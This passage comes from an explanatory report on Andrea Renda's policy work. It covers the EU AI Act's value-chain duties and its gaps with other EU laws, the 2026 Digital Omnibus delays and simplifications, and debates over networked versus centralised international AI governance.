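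General-purpose models made the problem harder. A vendor might build its CV tool on another company's language model that it could reach only through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model without access to its inner workings. The vendor would then be responsible for a system it could not inspect. Engler and Renda wanted the Act to discourage this arrangement in high-risk uses. They recommended only "soft commitments" for the models' developers, which according to Open Future's *CEPS paper on reconciling the AI value chain with the AI Act* (2022) meant a voluntary code of conduct.

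These two recommendations leave the vendor in a weak position, because it needs information from the model's developer to comply, but a developer that ignores a voluntary code can refuse to give it. EU lawmakers chose binding duties instead. ChatGPT came out two months after the paper, which probably made a purely voluntary approach harder to defend.

| Engler and Renda's recommendation | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
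|---|---|
| Discourage high-risk systems that reach general-purpose models through an API | Not adopted; the developer must give information to companies that build on its model (Article 53) |
| Voluntary commitments for developers of general-purpose models | Binding duties (Articles 53 and 55), with a voluntary code as one way to show compliance (Article 56) |
| Discourage the sale of high-risk software that trains a model but comes without data or a trained model | No specific rule, but suppliers must agree in writing what information and help they will give the provider (Article 25) |
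| Exempt open-source AI that someone puts online | Partly adopted; high-risk systems stay covered (Article 2), and open-source general-purpose models keep some duties (Article 53) |
| Clarify who counts as the provider | Partly adopted; Article 25 lists when another company takes over the role and requires the original provider to cooperate |
| Add duties for users, as a draft report in the European Parliament proposed | Largely adopted; "deployers" have their own duties (Article 26), and some must assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) |

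Under the exemption for open-source models, many developers don't have to supply documentation to the companies that use their models. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, reports that compliance information is especially hard to get for high-risk systems built on open-source models. Engler and Renda's approach would have made this problem worse.

It also remains hard to tell who the provider is. Under the Act, a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its new provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, still calls for clearer limits on what this means for the new and original providers. Meanwhile, the law is moving further from voluntary commitments, as negotiators have provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to developers of general-purpose models, with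 penalties for breaches, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

### Gaps between the Act and other laws

Renda and three co-authors compared the draft with 14 other pieces of EU legislation in a companion paper, *The AI Act and Emerging EU Digital Acquis* (Bogucki, Engler and colleagues, 2022), which the same institute helped to fund. ("Acquis" is the EU's term for its existing body of law.) They counted 35 overlaps, gaps and inconsistencies. They asked which risks no law would cover, while Engler and Renda's paper dealt with which company should carry a duty.

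In health, for example, the draft seemed to assume that the EU's rules on medical devices covered all AI in healthcare, but they don't cover apps that track medication or hospitals' administrative software. Large online platforms were another example. The Commission had left most of their algorithms to a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the biggest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights but doesn't refer to the AI Act's checks. The final Act narrows this gap only a little. Its preamble explains how the two sets of risk assessments fit together when a platform uses a general-purpose model, but recommendation algorithms are still not on the high-risk list.

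Bogucki and colleagues also criticised the draft's exemption for AI systems already in use. For example, software that monitors students during online exams had spread in the pandemic, and it could have stayed outside the rules indefinitely unless its maker changed it significantly. The adopted Act keeps this exemption for private users but sets a compliance deadline for systems meant for public authorities. Its bans apply to all systems, including those already in use. The Act follows two of their other recommendations more closely. It exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, and it strengthens enforcement through a new AI Office in the Commission, though mainly for general-purpose models.

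Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, had complained that the Commission's definition of AI would bring in ordinary software. Bogucki and colleagues took the opposite side. They thought that a very narrow definition, which EU governments were discussing, would leave substantial gaps, and they saw less danger in the Parliament's broader one. Renda also wrote a short explainer on the definition, *What's in a name?*, listed in CEPS's publication list *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final definition, a compromise, covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

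Bogucki and colleagues thought that perhaps the most significant gap in the draft was that it judged each system separately, so several low-risk systems could cause serious harm together without any of them facing the main duties. They hoped that a planned law on liability might cover such cases. The Commission proposed that law in September 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, and the gap is still largely open. Overlaps between the Act and other EU laws also remain a problem. In October 2025 the European Parliament's *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* again examined how the Act fits with the EU's rules on data, platforms and cybersecurity, and made new recommendations.

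## How does he think AI rules should be revised and coordinated between countries?

Renda and his co-authors want governments to coordinate AI rules through many linked institutions, such as the G7, the OECD and the bodies that write technical standards. They think it is too early for a single global authority. Renda's view of the EU's recent changes to its AI law is less clear. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), he and his four co-authors noted that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but did not say whether they approved.

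### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In EU jargon, an omnibus is a law that amends several others. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 16 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

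The official reason for the delay is that the EU wasn't ready. The AI Act sets broad duties, such as accuracy, and relies on standards bodies to work out how companies should meet them. The standards were late, and so were some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Lawmakers argue in the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) that keeping the original date could have raised companies' costs significantly. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once the standards were available, or by a final deadline at the latest, but lawmakers chose fixed dates.

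| | Original AI Act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Simplified quality system | Firms with fewer than 10 employees | Firms with fewer than 250 employees |
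| Staff training | Companies must ensure that staff know enough about AI | Companies must take measures to support that knowledge |
| Using sensitive personal data to find bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Also companies that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI, where strictly necessary |

The omnibus also bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that create child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. They can also cover a general image generator if it foreseeably produces such material and its developer hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent that.

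Machinery makers got much of what they wanted, as they will mainly follow machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope had also asked for relief for medical devices, but these stay under the AI Act. The Commission can limit particular duties for them only where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection.

Small companies may gain most from the simplified quality system, since the full one was by far the largest cost in Renda's 2021 study. A firm of 100 people can now use the simplified version, unless its turnover and assets are too large. How much firms save will depend on which parts the Commission lets them simplify.

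The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption that Renda and his co-authors criticised in 2022, which covers systems already in use. A vendor that launches a CV-screening tool in mid-2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers after the duties begin, without meeting them. Under the original dates, it would have had to launch the tool before August 2026 to qualify. The exemption is less useful for software that changes often, since a major redesign ends it.

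There is some progress on another of their 2022 complaints, the poor fit between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The Commission's AI Office will now supervise AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and will start from the risk assessments these companies already carry out under the Digital Services Act.

### Deeper cuts or lost protection?

Some critics think the duties themselves are too heavy, in which case a delay only postpones the burden. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and the demands on high-risk systems excessive. Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025) criticises the Commission's plans for adding inconsistencies and falling far short of transformative reform. The technology lobby CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google,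 wanted a higher computing threshold for models that pose "systemic risk", according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

They are right that the core requirements for a tool like the CV screener, such as risk management and human oversight, will be much the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. But "cosmetic" is too strong, because the machinery exemption and the simplified quality system are real cuts. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient, so fewer product features will count as high-risk.

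The opposite complaint is that the EU weakened protections before anyone had tried them. In *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, urged lawmakers to reject the deal and argued that the answer to slow preparation was guidance, resources and enforcement. Bruegel's *The European Commission's Digital Omnibus could increase risks, not growth* (2025), published shortly before the proposal, warned that the planned changes to AI and privacy law would endanger fundamental rights without making Europe more competitive. A consumer advocate told Euronews that the Commission's proposal was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

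That last charge doesn't fit the final AI law well. The delay helps companies of every size, and the relief on quality systems is for smaller ones. The largest developers' duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the omnibus gives the AI Office more control over systems that those developers build on their own models. EDRi's objection is stronger, because a job applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027 will lack protections that the EU had promised for 2026. Some of those protections would have gone unenforced in countries without a working authority, but the governments that were late in setting up authorities are among those that agreed to the delay.

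Both sides lack good evidence on costs and benefits. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticised the Commission for one-sided estimates of the savings and for proposing the changes without a full impact assessment like the one Renda's 2021 study supported. The Commission plans a wider review of the combined effect of its digital rules and expects to adopt it in early 2027.

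### Renda on European AI capacity

Renda's view of the omnibus isn't clear from his earlier work. In 2019 he wanted to try self-regulation first, but in 2022 he and his co-authors wanted to close several gaps in the draft law. The August 2026 briefing has half a sentence on the omnibus, which mentions the 16-month delay and says the Act's transparency rules took effect on time.

He has been more outspoken about the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's October 2025 plan to spread AI through eleven sectors of the economy. According to an unsigned brief from HumanXAI (2026), he thinks the strategy is a heavy burden to implement, has no dedicated budget, and may rely on programmes that don't serve industry's needs. The brief is a paraphrase, so his own words may have been more qualified. The plan's focus on sectors resembles his 2019 advice to concentrate on areas where Europe was already strong,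 and his doubts seem to be about how the plan will be funded and carried out. The Commission says existing EU programmes can supply the money, about €1 billion. That would be quicker than creating a new fund, but it works only if those programmes suit the companies meant to use them.

His think tank has also returned to the question of who pays when AI causes harm. CEPS's *The European approach to liability for the AI Age* describes a task force on the gap the Commission left when it withdrew its AI liability proposal. The concern is that systems outside the high-risk list can still do serious damage, and that victims can't be sure of their rights. The task force's position isn't necessarily Renda's.

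### The Forum for Cooperation on AI

Since about 2020, Renda and colleagues at the Brookings Institution have held private roundtables on international AI policy, called the Forum for Cooperation on AI. In October 2021 he, Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer and two others published a Brookings report for the forum, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*. Their case was partly economic, since compatible rules and the ability to move data across borders would make it much easier for a company to combine, for example, a language model from Canada, video analysis from Japan and network analysis from France. They recommended that governments agree on definitions, risks, "red lines" and auditing methods, develop standards together, share data, and run joint projects on technologies such as privacy-protecting tools.

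In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer, Renda and Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD official, rejected calls for one body to bring order to the many codes, declarations and institutes that governments and international organisations produced after ChatGPT. They called consolidation "premature and ill-suited" to the problem.

They had a technical reason and a political one. AI models change quickly, and even their developers don't fully understand them, so rules have to adapt fast and no single body will know enough. The United States and China also treat AI as a strategic asset, so an organisation that includes both can agree on little, while smaller groups of like-minded countries can go further. With several forums, work can continue in one when another stalls, and governments can see which approach succeeds. Each institution would do what it is best placed to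 do:

| Institution | Main job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Start initiatives among rich, like-minded countries | 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
| OECD | Spread principles to more countries and collect reports from companies | AI principles of 2019 |
| AI safety institutes | Test models and agree on methods | International network announced in November 2024 |
| Standards bodies | Write technical rules that work under different legal systems | A joint ISO and IEC committee with members from 59 countries |
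| UN | Bring in poorer countries, widen access to AI and assess the science | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

The code of conduct is their best example of how the network operates. In 2023 EU and US officials agreed in their Trade and Technology Council to draft a code for generative AI, and the White House obtained voluntary promises from the main developers. Within months, the G7 built its code on those promises. Another 49 governments then joined a group supporting it, and in 2024 the OECD developed a way for companies to report on how they follow it.

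This shows that a network can produce documents quickly and that other governments will sign up to them, but not that any developer made its models safer as a result. Political support can also fade. The reporting system was updated in May 2026, but G7 leaders didn't mention the process in the texts from their June summit in Évian, according to Tanner and colleagues.

Kerry and colleagues also compare AI governance to that of the internet, which has no central governing body. Loose groups of engineers, companies and other organisations set its technical rules. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone has a reason to follow the internet's protocols: a network that doesn't use them can't connect. A developer that ignores an AI safety code can still sell its model, and may even save money. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that AI raises much broader policy questions, and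 that the internet spread harmful information and needed security added later.

CEPS's donors have an interest in this debate. The 2025 paper discloses that Facebook, Google and Microsoft fund CEPS, and that Meta and Microsoft fund Brookings. The Tech Transparency Project had found no such disclosure in Renda's earlier papers. A network based largely on voluntary codes probably suits these companies better than a regulator with inspectors, though the paper's political argument doesn't depend on who funds CEPS and Brookings.

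A network this large is also hard to follow. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), which Renda also co-wrote, summarises an April 2026 roundtable on the problem. Some participants said that companies spend effort reconciling overlapping rules when they could be improving their practices, and that smaller organisations suffer most. Others warned that a common rule can be weakened to what the least demanding country will accept.

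The roundtable discussed a draft report, *Decoding AI Governance*, which proposes mapping how AI rules connect. A few documents would serve as "anchors", and others would "hook" onto them. A company could then see, for example, that following a US government framework already covers most of an international standard. Participants suggested building on the OECD's database of AI policies from more than 80 countries and its catalogue of testing tools, and some pointed to the work of an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability. The map would save companies work, but it wouldn't settle disagreements between governments about what AI should be allowed to do.

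### The case for a central body

The best-known alternative would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for something similar for the most advanced AI. A dangerous model can do harm far from where a company built it, so every country is exposed to the least careful developer. If that developer ignores one voluntary code, adding others won't help. Renda and his co-authors value the backups in a network, which help if a forum fails but not if a company refuses to cooperate.

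Kerry and colleagues reply that AI is unlike nuclear energy because it has so many ordinary uses. That is a good reason not to have one agency for all AI, but the proposals mostly concern the most powerful models, which Kerry and colleagues note few countries and companies can afford to build. There would therefore be few sites to inspect. According to the August 2026 briefing, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Inspection would get harder if cheaper models caught up, and Kerry and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a sign that this could happen.

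Their political objection is stronger. An inspectorate would need the consent of Washington and Beijing, and neither seems likely to give it soon. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has acknowledged American opposition to international regulation. China is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have agreed to establish. Participants in the forum's July 2026 roundtable noted that no Western country had joined and doubted that it involved clear commitments. Some also feared that rival American and Chinese initiatives would split AI governance into two blocs, which would not be the flexible network that Kerry and colleagues had in mind.

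The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the UN's advisory body had also assumed there would be more than one institution. But support for stronger oversight has grown since the 2025 paper. The EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed. By late November 2026, the EU was hoping for a global deal after the US midterm elections, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

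Guterres had called for a global governance system in July, at the first UN dialogue on AI to include all 193 member states. On 23 November he asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. This could be compatible with a network if the UN set common limits and left the testing to existing institutes. One speaker at the July roundtable imagined a similar role for the UN, comparing it to the conductor of an orchestra. It is less clear what the overseers could do if a government or company refused to cooperate, since coordination alone wouldn't compel them to.

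The UN dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027, and it has no mandate to meet after that. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the US and Chinese governments.
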